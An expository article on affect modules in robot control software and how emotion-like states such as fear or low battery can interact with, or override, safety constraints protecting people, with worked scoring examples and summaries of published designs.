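# Affect modules in robot action selection and their interaction with safety constraints

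## What an affect module and a safety constraint are

An affect module is a part of a robot's control software that maintains an emotion-like state, such as fear, guilt or "low battery", and uses it to influence what the robot does. The term doesn't imply that the robot feels anything. Many robots that could have such a module must also follow rules that protect people, and the module and the rules can favour different actions.

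For example, a home robot might have four per cent of its charge left when a person is sitting on the floor between it and its charger across the living room. The direct route takes twenty seconds and passes 20 centimetres from the person's hand. A detour behind the sofa takes a minute and stays more than a metre away. The robot can also wait until the person gets up, but it might run out of charge. A low-battery state raises the value of the direct route, and a safety rule counts against it. Which one prevails depends on how the designers connected the two.

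### How a robot settles on an action

Action selection is how a robot decides what to do next. It becomes difficult when two behaviours (software components that each do one job) need the same motors at the same time. An arbitration rule decides which one gets control. In *Architectural Mechanisms for Dynamic Changes of Behavior Selection Strategies in Behavior-Based Systems* (2004), Scheutz and Andronache sort these rules into competitive ones, where one behaviour controls the motors, and cooperative ones, which merge several behaviours' outputs into a single command.

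The best-known competitive scheme with a fixed order is the subsumption architecture, which Brooks introduced in *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* (1986). Layer zero avoids contact with objects, layer one wanders, layer two heads for distant places that look reachable, and later layers build maps and make plans. The engineers debug each layer and then leave it unchanged, but a new layer can read the data of the layers below it and replace their signals with its own. Contact avoidance is at the bottom because the robot needs it first, but the wiring lets upper layers override it. Brooks intended each level of competence to include the earlier ones, so that a wandering robot still does not hit things, but the designer must ensure this because the suppression mechanism does not enforce it. Avoidance is not absolute inside its own module either, because the module treats each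 sonar reading as a repulsive force that fades with the square of the distance, adds the desired heading as a driving force, and moves the robot in the direction of the sum.

Winner-take-all arbitration replaces the fixed order with activation levels. Each behaviour computes its own level, and only the behaviour with the highest level controls the motors. Suppose the home robot has a "recharge" behaviour that scores the direct route highest and a "keep distance" behaviour that scores waiting highest. The robot drives past the person's hand if "recharge" is more active and stands still if "keep distance" is. It never takes the detour, because neither behaviour scores the detour highest.

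Weighted scores can find the detour. Each behaviour rates every option, say from −1 to +1, and the arbiter picks the option with the highest weighted sum. If "recharge" gives the direct route +1, the detour +0.6 and waiting −0.5, while "keep distance" gives them −1, +0.5 and +1, then equal weights of one half yield 0, 0.55 and 0.25, and the detour wins. The drawback is that the person's safety becomes one term in a sum. Schemes that blend motor commands, rather than scoring whole options, have a further weakness. Scheutz and Andronache point out that a move to the left and a move downwards can both be clear while the diagonal between them hits an obstacle.

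Designers can also mix the types. Scheutz and Andronache describe alarm systems that interrupt any behaviour and take over the motors in an emergency, while ordinary behaviours share control the rest of the time.

### What an affect module adds

The importance of a goal changes with the situation. Brooks gives the example of a robot inspecting a railway line. Once it hears a train, getting off the track becomes far more important than inspecting the last ten sleepers. An affect module is one way to make a robot's priorities depend on its situation. In the home robot, it would hold a homeostatic drive, a signal that grows as an internal variable, here battery charge, moves away from its target. A robot with artificial fear also needs an appraisal step, which rates the situation as good or bad for the robot and sets the affective state accordingly. Designers compute this state with various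 formulas, but it often affects arbitration through a gain, a multiplier that strengthens or weakens a behaviour or a value.

Arbib and Fellous, in *Emotions* (2004), separate emotional expression, which serves communication and social coordination, from emotion that organises behaviour through action selection, attention and learning. Their example of expression is Kismet, a robot that signals an emotional state to people through its face, gaze and voice. Their example of the organising kind is a small six-legged robot with a controller based on the praying mantis, in which hunger drove the pursuit of prey and fear drove the avoidance of predators. A robot can have one kind without the other. It might display a worried face while its motors run exactly as before, or have no face but a low-battery state that changes its route. Only the organising kind can compete with a safety rule for control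 of the motors.

Recognising human emotion is perception, and does not require an affect module. A robot could infer from a camera image that the person on the floor looks startled, and slow down, without any affective state of its own. According to Arbib and Fellous, some would hold that a robot sophisticated enough to deal with people socially must have emotions, while others distinguish having a model of another agent's emotions from having emotions oneself. For the narrower purpose of action selection, recognition becomes an input to an affect module when it alters a state that the robot keeps and that state then changes the robot's choices.

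Arbib and Fellous also define a motivational system in a way that closely fits the battery case. The system evaluates the current state and adjusts the relative weighting of the robot's functions, making one more urgent and others less so. They suggest that a robot can save effort by first choosing a mode, such as feeding or fleeing in an animal, and then an action within it. They acknowledge that committing quickly to one group of strategies may exclude the most appropriate one, occasionally with disastrous results. A home robot that has switched into a recharging mode compares routes to the charger and may no longer consider waiting for the person to move. They also note the opposite failure, in which worry favours caution so strongly that it blocks a necessary fast response. Arbib and Fellous base this conceptual argument on animal neuroscience and do not measure how often robots show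 these possible faults.

### Soft penalties, hard constraints and priority rules

Someone has to express a safety requirement as a quantity before software can follow it. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) represents each requirement as a function c that must not exceed zero. If the robot should stay at least half a metre from people and d is its distance from them in metres, then c = 0.5 − d. The direct route violates this requirement because c reaches 0.3, while the detour keeps c below zero.

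A soft penalty lowers the score of an unsafe action, but a large enough benefit can outweigh it. Suppose reaching the charger is worth 10 points by the direct route and 7 by the detour, and passing within half a metre of a person's hand subtracts 5. The direct route then scores 5, so the robot takes the detour. If a low-battery state doubles the value of charging, the direct route scores 15 and the detour 14, and the robot drives past the hand even though nothing has malfunctioned. The formulation by Brunke and colleagues allows a violation of size ε and adds a penalty that is zero only when ε is zero, which encourages compliance but does not ensure it.

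Soft penalties are nonetheless common, especially in reinforcement learning, where a robot learns by trial and reward. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that most research on safe reinforcement learning uses them, chiefly because they require no explicit model of the robot or its surroundings. The learner can try every action, including the unsafe ones, and learn from the penalties, which is tolerable in a simulator.

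A hard constraint rules out an action whatever its benefit. If d ≥ 0.5 must hold at every moment, the robot cannot take the direct route, regardless of its battery level. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) uses the same kind of minimum distance as its example and contrasts it with penalties for collisions, because the constraint aims to prevent every collision, even during learning. Engineers often enforce such a constraint with a safety filter, a separate component that checks each proposed action and blocks or corrects unsafe ones. A probabilistic constraint falls between a penalty and a hard constraint, since its condition must hold with at least a stated probability, such as 99 per cent.

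*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) notes that hard constraints require an accurate model and may make the robot overcautious. Sometimes no action satisfies them. If the person leans over until the robot is 30 centimetres away, every possible next movement may still leave the robot inside the forbidden zone. The same review describes a hybrid that enforces the constraint when it can be met and applies a penalty when it can't. Whether a robot's constraint is hard therefore depends partly on what its software does when no action satisfies it.

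A priority rule ranks goals so that a lower goal counts only among actions that satisfy every higher one. The technical name is lexicographic, because dictionaries order words by their first letter, then by their second. *Hierarchical Task Model Predictive Control for Sequential Mobile Manipulation Tasks* (2026), which concerns robot arms on moving bases, describes the usual procedure: optimise the first goal, add a constraint that forbids any loss on it, optimise the second goal under that constraint, and continue down the list. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Path Finding with Lexicographic Cost Preferences* (2025) gives safety before energy in human–robot interaction as a natural case for such an ordering. Suppose the home robot's estimated chance of touching the person is 2 per cent on the direct route and 0.1 per cent for both the detour and waiting. The rule discards the direct route,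 then chooses between the other two on the basis of the battery, which favours the detour. Unlike a hard constraint, a priority rule like this still gives an answer when every option carries some risk.

A very large penalty does not, in general, do the same job as a safety constraint, as Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) explain in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*. Their "safety first" axiom states that any gamble with a positive probability of a critically unsafe outcome, however small, is worse than any safe gamble. No single score can represent such a preference. If harm carries a finite penalty L, a probability p of harm lowers the score by p × L, and any benefit above that figure outweighs the risk. They illustrate the safety-first preference with a small planning problem in which some moves carry a 0.1 probability of an unsafe result. From one starting point, the best policy gives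 up a high reward for a safer path; from another, where both directions are equally safe, it pursues the reward. A big enough penalty would produce the same choices if there were a short list of options and a ceiling on every benefit, but a gain that keeps growing as the battery drains removes that ceiling.

Under the strict version of the rule, if the estimated risk were 0.1 per cent for the detour and 0.09 per cent for waiting, the robot would wait until its battery ran flat. Estimated risks are rarely exactly equal, so the second goal would hardly ever affect the choice. Some algorithms therefore allow a stated amount of slack on each goal, which makes the rule usable but lets the robot accept a small, bounded loss on one goal for a gain on the next.

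### Asimov's First Law

The most familiar priority rule comes from Isaac Asimov's fiction. Under his laws, a robot "may not injure a human being" or let one come to harm through inaction. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with that First Law, and it must protect its own existence unless doing so conflicts with either of the other laws. Recharging is self-preservation, so it has the lowest priority, and a home robot that followed these laws would let its battery run out rather than risk hurting the person on the floor. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) still includes the laws among its hand-written rule sets for robots.

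The laws do not work as a strict ordering throughout, even in "Runaround", the story that introduced them. The Conversation's *Asimov's laws of robotics aren't the moral guidelines they appear to be* retells the plot, in which a robot is ordered to fetch selenium from a place where toxic gas threatens to destroy it. The robot retreats from the gas, turns back as the threat recedes, and goes round in circles. If obedience strictly outranked self-protection, it would have gone in. Instead, the two act as weighted forces, and the robot circles where they balance. It stops only when the humans put themselves in danger, which triggers the First Law.

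As written, the First Law cannot run on a machine, because sensors do not measure "harm". *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2020) observes that, taken literally, the law would prohibit a car from braking suddenly to avoid a crash, since braking can cause whiplash. It would also prohibit a surgical robot from making the first incision. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives the example of a home robot that must decide whether to stop its owner from leaving the house because traffic is dangerous, when confinement is also harmful. "Human" needs a definition too. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) warns that robots may lack a correct definition of the word or be misinformed about who is human. In an ordinary home, a detector trained on standing adults might miss somebody lying under a blanket, and the robot would then fail to apply a rule about people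 to them.

*The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) was an early attempt to define harm as conditions that a planning program could check. Its "dont-disturb" constraint requires that a condition that holds at the start still holds after every action in the plan. A weaker constraint, "restore", allows the agent to violate the condition during the plan if it restores it by the end. Dont-disturb always overrides the user's goal, and the goal always overrides restore. For example, if a program must never delete files without a backup and is told to free disk space, it must archive a file before deleting it, find another plan, or refuse.

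In the living room, the condition would be "the robot is at least half a metre from every person". Dont-disturb covers only the effects of the agent's own actions, so the translation loses most of the clause about inaction. The scheme also assumes that the agent has complete and correct information and is the only cause of change, and a person standing up violates the second assumption. Weld and Etzioni offered it to illustrate the technical problems rather than as the right formalisation. Half a metre is also only a proxy for safety, because a robot can keep that distance and still pull a kettle off the table by its cord.

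### What each kind of evidence can show

Few experiments have measured harm to people directly, so most of the evidence on affect modules and safety is indirect. A published design can show that an affective state feeds into action selection, and by what path, but not how the finished robot behaves around people. Theoretical analysis can work out when a gain will outweigh a penalty, but not whether working robots reach that point. Experiments with simulated and physical robots record what the machines did, though results about battery life or task success are weak evidence about injury. When developers demonstrate a rule checker, they show that it handled the cases they tried. A mathematical guarantee covers every case within its assumptions, but it no longer holds when a sensor or a model is wrong. Researchers who work on language models can alter an internal representation of an emotion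 and watch the output change, which is good evidence of cause, but a change in text may not carry over to a robot's movements. Safety standards and product law establish what manufacturers have to do, not whether they comply.

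## How affect modules are built into action selection

Most affect modules follow the same sequence: an event occurs, an appraisal step rates it, the module combines the rating with its existing state, and the resulting state influences the robot's actions until it fades. Engineers have implemented these steps in very different ways. In *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots*, Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2017) surveyed 52 papers on artificial emotion in systems that learn from reward. The designs are hard to rank because the survey found no test scenario that another group had reproduced, and many papers gave too little detail to rebuild the system.

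### From an event to an appraisal

Suppose a child runs towards the home robot. The appraisal step converts the sensor readings at time step t into a number a(t), from 0 for no threat to 1 for the greatest threat the module can represent. A designer could write a fixed rule that, for example, sets a(t) to 0 when the child is more than two metres away and to 1 within half a metre, and interpolates linearly in between. Moerland and colleagues call such direct links from sensor to emotion hard-wired. One of their examples is a system by Tsankova in which the collision detector raises frustration.

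Many designs also use the robot's internal condition. In an early system by Gadanho and Hallam, collisions raised fear, but less so when the robot was hungry or restless. A shortage of energy could therefore weaken caution during appraisal, before behaviours competed for control of the motors.

Other designs use measures that apply to any task. Sequeira and colleagues define relevance as 1/(1 + d), where d is the estimated distance to the goal, so the charger has a relevance of 0.25 from three steps away and 1 on arrival. A design can also derive the emotion from the learner's own estimates of future reward. Salichs and Malfaz set the fear of a situation to the worst value the agent has ever recorded there, so one bad collision in a doorway can permanently raise the agent's fear of it.

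The names of these measures don't reliably indicate what they calculate. Moerland and colleagues found that "control" is high in one system when there are no obstacles, in another when the agent has visited the place often, and in a third when the agent has succeeded more often than it has failed. A robot in a cluttered but familiar room would have low control by the first definition and high control by the second.

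### The stored state and its decay

The simplest way to store an emotion-like state is as a running average of the appraisals:

e(t+1) = λe(t) + (1 − λ)a(t)

Here e is the state, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the old state kept at each step. With λ = 0.9, each new state is nine-tenths of the old state plus one-tenth of the new appraisal. If fear starts at 0 and the appraisal stays at 1, fear rises to 0.10, 0.19 and 0.27 over the first three steps and reaches 0.65 after ten. Once the child has gone and the appraisal drops to 0, fear falls by a tenth of its value at each step and halves in about seven steps.

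Averaging protects the robot from sensor noise, because a single false reading of 1 lifts the state only to 0.1. It also delays the response to a real event. If avoidance begins when fear passes 0.6, the robot needs nine updates to start avoiding, which takes 0.9 seconds at ten updates per second. A child running at two metres per second covers 1.8 metres in that time.

A single λ makes the state rise and fall at the same rate, but designers often want different rates. *The Impact of Durative State on Action Selection* (Bryson, 2008) describes emotions as roughly the inverse of drives. An emotion rises quickly in response to events and fades slowly, whereas hunger builds slowly and falls quickly with eating. A designer can produce the emotional pattern with two values of λ, for example 0.5 while the appraisal exceeds the state and 0.99 otherwise. One step of full threat then raises fear from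 0 to 0.5, and fear takes about 69 steps to halve.

In *Architectural Roles of Affect and How to Evaluate Them in Artificial Agents*, Scheutz models mood with two states, one for positive and one for negative affect. Each success moves positive affect a set fraction of the remaining distance towards 1, and each failure does the same for negative affect. With a fraction of 0.1, this rise is the same as the one given by the formula above with λ = 0.9 and an appraisal of 1. When nothing happens, both states decay towards 0 slowly enough to act as a memory of recent success and failure.

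### Reward as a return to internal targets

A homeostatic drive needs a different formula, because it measures a shortage inside the robot. Let hᵢ be an internal variable such as battery charge, hᵢ* its target, and θᵢ the weight that the designer gives it. Moerland and colleagues write the total drive as the weighted distance from all the targets:

D(t) = Σ θᵢ |hᵢ* − hᵢ(t)|

The reward at each step is the amount by which the drive has fallen:

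r(t) = D(t−1) − D(t)

With a target of full charge, a weight of 1 and a battery at 4 per cent, the home robot's drive is 0.96. Charging to 14 per cent lowers the drive to 0.86 and earns a reward of 0.10. Once the battery is full, staying on the charger earns no further reward. Every variable here describes the robot, so the person on the floor affects its reward only if the designer adds a variable or a separate reward for their safety.

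Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, developed this definition of reward as a theory of animal behaviour. They proved that an animal that maximises such rewards also minimises its deviations from the targets over time, provided that it discounts the future, meaning that it counts later rewards for less. In discrete steps the argument fits on one line. If γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that multiplies the reward once for every step of delay, then

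Σ γᵗ [D(t) − D(t+1)] = D(0) − (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ D(t+1)

The left side is the total discounted reward. The starting drive D(0) is fixed, so the robot can increase its reward only by reducing the discounted sum of later drives on the right. Without discounting, the intermediate gains and losses cancel out and only the first and last drives matter. A robot whose charge drops from 50 to 1 per cent before rising to 90 would then earn the same total reward as one that charges straight from 50 to 90.

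The theory also allows the drive to grow faster than the shortage, which explains why food is more rewarding to a hungrier animal. Suppose the home robot's drive is the square of its missing charge. Gaining ten percentage points of charge then gives a reward of 0.182 when the battery is at 4 per cent and 0.03 when it is at 80 per cent, a sixfold difference. The shape of the drive curve can therefore produce a low-battery gain without an explicit multiplier in the software.

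Keramati and Gutkin did not build a robot, but several artificial agents surveyed by Moerland and colleagues earn reward in the same way. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* (2024) applies the idea to deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns the behaviour.

### Effects on learning, exploration and planning

Moerland and colleagues group the effects of an emotion by the part of the learning system it changes: the reward, the description of the situation, the settings of the learning process or the choice of action. In several systems the emotion changes none of these, although a robot could still display it to people. Scheutz lists twelve possible roles for affect, including alarms, action selection, goal management, memory control, attention and information filtering. Most of the work Scheutz reviews concerns the simpler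 roles, and little of it examines how affect interacts with planning and reasoning.

An affective term in the reward changes what a robot learns, so its influence can outlast the affective state that produced it. Every such design in the survey adds the emotional reward to the task reward, so one can offset the other, as with a soft penalty. The learner must also observe its internal state, or it cannot learn that the charger is worth visiting only when the battery is low. In the social robot Maggie, an active fear state replaces the dominant drive in the description of the situation, so Maggie learns a separate set of action values for that state.

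Affect can also change how often a robot tries an action other than the one it rates highest. A common rule selects each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the action's estimated value and β sets how strongly the robot favours the best option. If the home robot values the detour at 1 and the direct route at 0, it takes the direct route 27 per cent of the time at β = 1 and less than 1 per cent of the time at β = 5. Broekens and colleagues connected β to valence, a score for how well things are going. In such a system, a change in valence can make the robot take the direct route past the person's hand more often, even though it still values the detour more.

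In another design by Broekens and colleagues, valence reflects how recent rewards compare with the long-term average. Valence sets a threshold that determines how deeply the agent simulates the future before it acts. Von Haugwitz and colleagues changed the learning process by setting the discount factor to 1 minus fear. If fear reaches 0.9, a reward two steps away counts for only a hundredth of its full value. The agent is therefore most short-sighted when its fear is highest, which is odd because designers usually associate fear with caution.

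### Weighting and switching behaviours

The most direct use of affect is to make one behaviour stronger than another. In Scheutz's simulations, controllers evolved over many generations, and the useful connections were gains. A hunger-like state strengthened the pull towards food, and a fear-like state strengthened the push away from other agents and obstacles. Brooks used the same kind of forces for contact avoidance, but in Scheutz's simulations their strength depends on the agent's condition.

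Scheutz also uses mood to adjust an estimate of expected utility. Let p be the probability that an action succeeds, b its benefit and c its cost. The robot calculates

u = (1 + P² − N²) × p × b − c

where P is positive affect and N is negative affect. Scheutz's example is a robot that must decide whether to ask for directions in a noisy place. Suppose asking succeeds half the time, brings a benefit of 10 and costs 4. In a neutral mood the result is 1, so the robot asks. After several failures have raised N to 0.6, the result is −0.8, and it stops asking.

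The multiplier scales the benefit but not the cost, so a run of successes could outweigh a soft penalty, as the low-battery state did on the route past the person's hand. The successes need not be relevant, because any completed activity can raise positive affect. Scheutz acknowledges this and recommends the method only when better estimates are unavailable.

Affect can also replace one behaviour with another. Moerland and colleagues report that both Tsankova and Hasson and colleagues used high frustration this way. The idea is that a robot that keeps failing should try something else.

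### The AASBA scheme

Scheutz's *Affective Action Selection and Behavior Arbitration for Autonomous Robots* describes a more elaborate version, called AASBA, in which affective states do the arbitration themselves. The architecture consists of nodes, each with an activation level and usually an action. In ordinary winner-take-all arbitration, a program outside the architecture compares these levels. AASBA gives that job to an affective node, so other nodes can delay or block it.

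Scheutz's introductory example has nodes for foraging, playing and hunger. The hunger node constantly compares the other two and passes control to the more active one. Scheutz then adds a persistence node, which has no action of its own. It jumps to a high level after every switch and slowly decays. While persistence is higher than hunger, the hunger node cannot make its comparison, so an agent that is playing goes on playing even if foraging has become more active.

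The activation x of each node follows the rule

x(t) = x(t−1) + minmax(t, x(t−1), net(t)) − decay(t, x(t−1), goal(t))

The net input adds weighted signals from the robot's external and internal sensors, nodes outside the cluster and any measure of progress, then subtracts the activation of rival nodes within the cluster. The minmax function keeps the activation level within its permitted range. The decay function moves the level towards the value where it would settle without input. For hunger, that value is close to the maximum because hunger grows without food.

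For a physical robot in an office, Scheutz defined three tasks: exploring the room, finding soda cans and playing hide-and-seek with a person. Three affective states, curiosity, interest and playfulness, represent how active each task is. Four others determine when the robot compares them:

- Boredom rises while the robot is inactive and falls when it uses its motors.
- Frustration rises while a task runs and whenever an action fails. It falls slightly when the robot completes part of its goal.
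- Persistence falls while a task runs, although repeated failures raise it.
- Agitation is a longer-term record of failure, and a completed task lowers it.

The robot compares its tasks when frustration exceeds persistence, or when boredom exceeds the gap between the two. With persistence at 0.8 and frustration at 0.3, for instance, boredom has to pass 0.5. If another task is more active, that task takes control. Persistence and boredom return to their resting values, and frustration restarts at the current level of agitation. If the current task is still the most active, it continues, but agitation first increases by the difference between persistence and frustration. After many failures, frustration therefore starts high, and the robot soon compares its tasks again.

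Scheutz had run only a few unsystematic trials, but their results matched the prediction that a person would have to ask a robot exploring a new room many times before it switched to hide-and-seek. This is harmless in a game, but if an engineer made the robot handle a request to stop in the same way, the person might have to repeat that too.

The affective states form the top layer of the robot's architecture, above behaviours that include collision-free navigation. Scheutz describes no separate component that checks whether the behaviour they select is safe. Learning could change the weights between nodes and so reorganise the robot's priorities without a redesign. Scheutz considers this an advantage, but the same flexibility would be a weakness in a rule that protects people.

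### Interrupting the current plan

Comparing tasks from time to time is too slow for some events. In *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, Simon (1967) proposed that human emotion is a mechanism for interrupting the current task when such events occur. He assumed that the mind does only a few things at once and normally works through its goals in a queue. A queue works if every goal can wait its turn, but an organism that finishes its current task before responding to a predator may not survive.

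In Simon's theory, an interrupt system must watch for urgent conditions almost continuously while the main activity goes on, and it must be able to set that activity aside. Simon names three sources of interruption: sudden events in the environment, urgent bodily needs, and memories that arouse anxiety. A bodily need interrupts only when the drive passes a threshold of urgency. In the home robot, a running child and a nearly empty battery could both trigger an interruption, and the theory does not specify that the child should take priority.

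An intense stimulus that persists may also keep interrupting the response it triggered. A robot backing away from a child could trigger the alarm again at every step, restart its retreat each time and end up standing in the doorway. Simon observes that learning reduces the need for interruptions. A novice cyclist keeps breaking off a conversation to attend to the road, while a skilled one has combined talking and riding into a single program with balance as a side condition. Similarly, a robot whose planner already includes the minimum distance to people would seldom need an emergency stop.

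Sloman applied a similar idea to the design of artificial minds. *Damasio, Descartes, Alarms and Meta-management* (Sloman, 1998) combines a reactive layer, a deliberative layer for planning and a "meta-management" layer with one or more global alarm systems. *What Are Emotion Theories About?* (Sloman, 2004) describes an alarm as taking inputs from many parts of the architecture and being able to reorganise all of them very quickly. An alarm has to rely on simple pattern recognition to be that fast, so Sloman calls such processes "relatively stupid", and an alarm may, for example, mistake a falling cushion for a child.

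Whether an alarm protects people depends on what triggers it and what action it starts. An alarm that stops the motors when the robot detects a person protects that person. But if a low battery triggers an alarm that sends the robot rushing to its charger, that alarm can also override the robot's plan, even when the plan is to wait until a person has moved.

### Attention, speed and style of movement

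Affect could also influence what a robot perceives. Scheutz's possible roles for affect include selecting which data to process and blocking information from some channels. For example, a robot might search its camera images for the charger more often as its battery runs down. If that left less computing time for detecting people, a safety rule could fail because its information was out of date.

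*Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (Solms, Grimbly and colleagues, 2026) describes a virtual agent with three competing needs. The agent identifies the most pressing need by considering the other needs and the opportunities around it. It then chooses a course of action and monitors how well that works, while handling the remaining needs with fixed routines.

Solms and colleagues object to merging needs into a weighted sum such as the drive D above. An animal in a burning building that scores 8 out of 10 for both overheating and suffocation could lower its total by avoiding the flames, and still suffocate. Their agent also ranks its options by a single number, but calculates it from a model that keeps the needs separate. Their argument is about the agent's own survival, but it applies equally to a sum that includes a person's safety.

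In other designs, affect changes how a robot moves. Williams and colleagues trained two nodes to adjust a robot's navigation, and named them "happy" and "fear" after training. Progress and a sense of control activated the "happy" node, while pain and uncertainty suppressed it. This node increased the robot's speed and reduced its "local cost bias", a setting of the navigation algorithm. Pain and novelty activated the "fear" node, which had the opposite effect. A robot of this type speeds up when things are going well, but its progress is a poor indicator of how close people are.

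### Why designers use affect

Designers mostly justify affect modules by pointing to limits on time and computing power. Scheutz concedes that affect cannot beat an optimal algorithm with complete information, but a robot rarely has that information and may not have time to run the algorithm. An affective state summarises past experience in one or two numbers and supports a quick choice that is good enough. Scheutz therefore proposes judging affective designs by their performance divided by the resources they use. In chess, this is the number of games won divided by the computation used to win them. The ratio is less suitable for rare and serious harm, because saving computation does not make up for an injury.

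Bryson gives a different reason, which is that lasting states prevent dithering. If the home robot recharged only while its battery was below 20 per cent, it would leave the charger at 21 per cent, use up the gain on the way to its next job and turn back. Bryson's solution is a latch with two thresholds and one bit of memory. The robot might start charging at 20 per cent and stop at 90, with the bit recording whether it is charging. Bryson argues that hormones and other chemical signals provide this persistence in animals. They last for minutes or longer, while the electrical activity that sequences individual actions changes within tens of milliseconds.

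In Bryson's original arrangement, the latch determines whether eating is a candidate, but a fixed order determines which candidate wins, so an agent that is eating will still flee from a predator, however hungry it is. Bryson later concluded that the choice among some top-level goals needs graded activation that spreads between them. This makes the behaviour more flexible, but a sufficiently active drive might then override a goal that the fixed order would have protected.

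Other motives include faster learning, better switching between goals and more convincing interaction with people. Scheutz suggests that AASBA could interest the entertainment industry because observers find its behaviour largely unpredictable, though few people would want that in a robot working close to them. Sloman, a sceptic, argues that intelligent robots with limited resources need mechanisms such as alarms, and that emotional states can arise as a side effect. It does not follow that the states themselves are necessary, and they can interfere with sensible decisions.

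### Designs from 2025 and 2026

Some recent systems still use explicit scores to select actions, as older ones did. *Building Socio-Affective Artificial Intelligence for Interactive Multi-Agent Simulations* (Berga, 2026) presents AGIMUD, a text-based game world whose characters combine a language model with components for emotion and social reasoning. The model proposes an action, and the program selects the option with the highest total score for personal values, social norms, beliefs about others and fairness. The published sum has no separate term for emotion. Berga describes the check against a catalogue of permitted actions as a safety layer, but the program adds unlisted proposals to the options. The catalogue also includes "attacking others", so whether a character attacks depends on the score.

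Robot designers have begun to move affect into learned policies, which are neural networks that convert observations directly into actions. *Beyond Tasks* (Menik and Jayalath, 2026) contrasts this approach with earlier animal-like robots such as Sony's AIBO, whose behaviour depended largely on hand-built architectures. One of its examples is EmoLo, which learns emotion-inspired walking styles within a reinforcement-learning policy. Another system, Olaf, learns whole-body movements that preserve the expressive style of an animated character, although it does not model emotions as such.

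Menik and Jayalath propose a middle layer of animal-like behaviour that would continually coordinate attention, exploration, hazard avoidance and distance from others. It could form part of a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. Affect would influence the same layer that governs the robot's other actions. The paper sets out a research programme and does not test such a robot.

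This kind of integration would make the influence of affect harder to isolate. An engineer can find the multiplier in Scheutz's utility formula and cap it, but a single trained network spreads the effect of an emotional style on speed, turning and distance from people over many learned weights. Engineers can measure that effect by running the robot in many situations, but they can't adjust it by changing a single number. Menik and Jayalath also suggest an alternative that uses separately trained models for locomotion, social engagement and affect-related responses. This would at least leave an identifiable connection between affect and movement where a designer could place a limit.

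## Why an affect module can override the protection of people

An affect module can defeat a safety rule by making the robot's own benefit count for more than the risk to a person, or by distorting the information the rule relies on.

Suppose a large dog rushes at the home robot in a narrow hallway, and a person is standing right behind the robot. "Retreat past the person" has a self-protection value of 1.0 and a 0.2 risk of knocking the person over. "Stop" has a self-protection value of only 0.2, because the dog may still bite, but it carries no risk to the person. The robot takes the action with the higher score:

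score = g × value − 5 × risk

Here g is the gain that fear applies to self-protection, and 5 is the weight that the designers gave to the risk of harm.

### The direct route: fear outweighs the risk

When the robot is calm, g is 1. Retreating then scores 0 and stopping scores 0.2, so the robot stops. Fear raises both scores, but the score for retreating rises faster because that action has the higher value. Once g exceeds 1.25, g − 1 is greater than 0.2g and the robot retreats. At g = 2, retreating scores 1.0 and stopping scores 0.4, so the robot drives past the person. Its estimate of the risk is still correct, and no component has failed.

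A larger penalty raises the threshold but doesn't remove it. The robot retreats when g exceeds the penalty weight times the difference in risk, divided by the difference in value. With a weight of 50, the threshold in the hallway rises to 12.5, but for a retreat with a risk of 0.02 it falls back to 1.25.

Designers could also cap the gain. If g can never exceed 3 and values run from 0 to 1, a weight of 300 on risk ensures that no benefit outweighs a risk of more than 0.01. But with that weight, a calm robot would hardly move when people were near, because at g = 1 it would give up an advantage of 0.8 to avoid an extra risk of about 0.003.

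The effect also depends on which term fear multiplies. If g multiplied the risk instead of the value, retreating would score −1 at g = 2 and stopping would still score 0.2, so the same fear would make the robot more careful.

A hard limit on risk prevents the affect module from directly overriding the protection of people. If the designers remove every action with a risk above 0.05, the robot can no longer retreat, so it stops at every value of g.

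### The indirect route: fear changes the estimate

The hard limit applies only to the risk that the robot estimates. Suppose the estimate of 0.2 combines a 0.04 risk of hitting the person where they stand with a 0.16 risk that they step into the robot's path. To estimate the second risk, the robot has to watch how the person is moving. If fear narrows its attention to the dog, it may miss the person's first step and put the total risk at 0.04. The limit of 0.05 then allows retreating, and at g = 2 retreating scores higher, 1.8 to 0.4, even though the real risk is still 0.2.

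| Fear gain g | Stop | Retreat, estimated risk 0.2 | Retreat, estimated risk 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

With the limit in place, the robot cannot choose the retreat in the third column, whatever its score. In the last column, the false estimate lets the retreat pass the limit and also shrinks its penalty, so the robot would retreat even at g = 1.

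This fault is harder to find than the direct one because the check works as designed. Engineers who tested it alone with accurate risk estimates would see it reject the retreat every time. They could add a safety margin by lowering the limit. The current limit of 0.05 catches a true risk of 0.2 as long as the estimate is no more than four times too low, but here fear made it five times too low. If five were known to be the worst case, a limit of 0.01 would be strict enough. However, a calm robot with accurate estimates would then refuse actions with a risk of 0.02, which the current limit allows, and the worst case is hard to establish when a neural network produces the estimate.

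Researchers have already built the first step in this process. *Emotional metacontrol of attention* describes a robot in which emotion modulates sensorimotor processing during a visual search. The robot's task was to find things, so the paper does not show that such a robot would overlook a person.

Fear can also reduce the weight an agent gives to a risk without changing its perception. In the design by von Haugwitz and colleagues, fear makes the agent short-sighted, so a 0.2 risk of a collision two steps ahead would count as only 0.002 at a fear of 0.9.

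### Fear that lasts and checks that never finish

An affective state can also outlast its cause. In the earlier discussion of decay, fear rises quickly and fades slowly. If g = 1 + 2 × fear, one step of full threat raises fear to 0.5 and g to 2. Fear then takes about 138 steps, or 14 seconds at ten updates per second, to fall to 0.125, which brings g back to 1.25.

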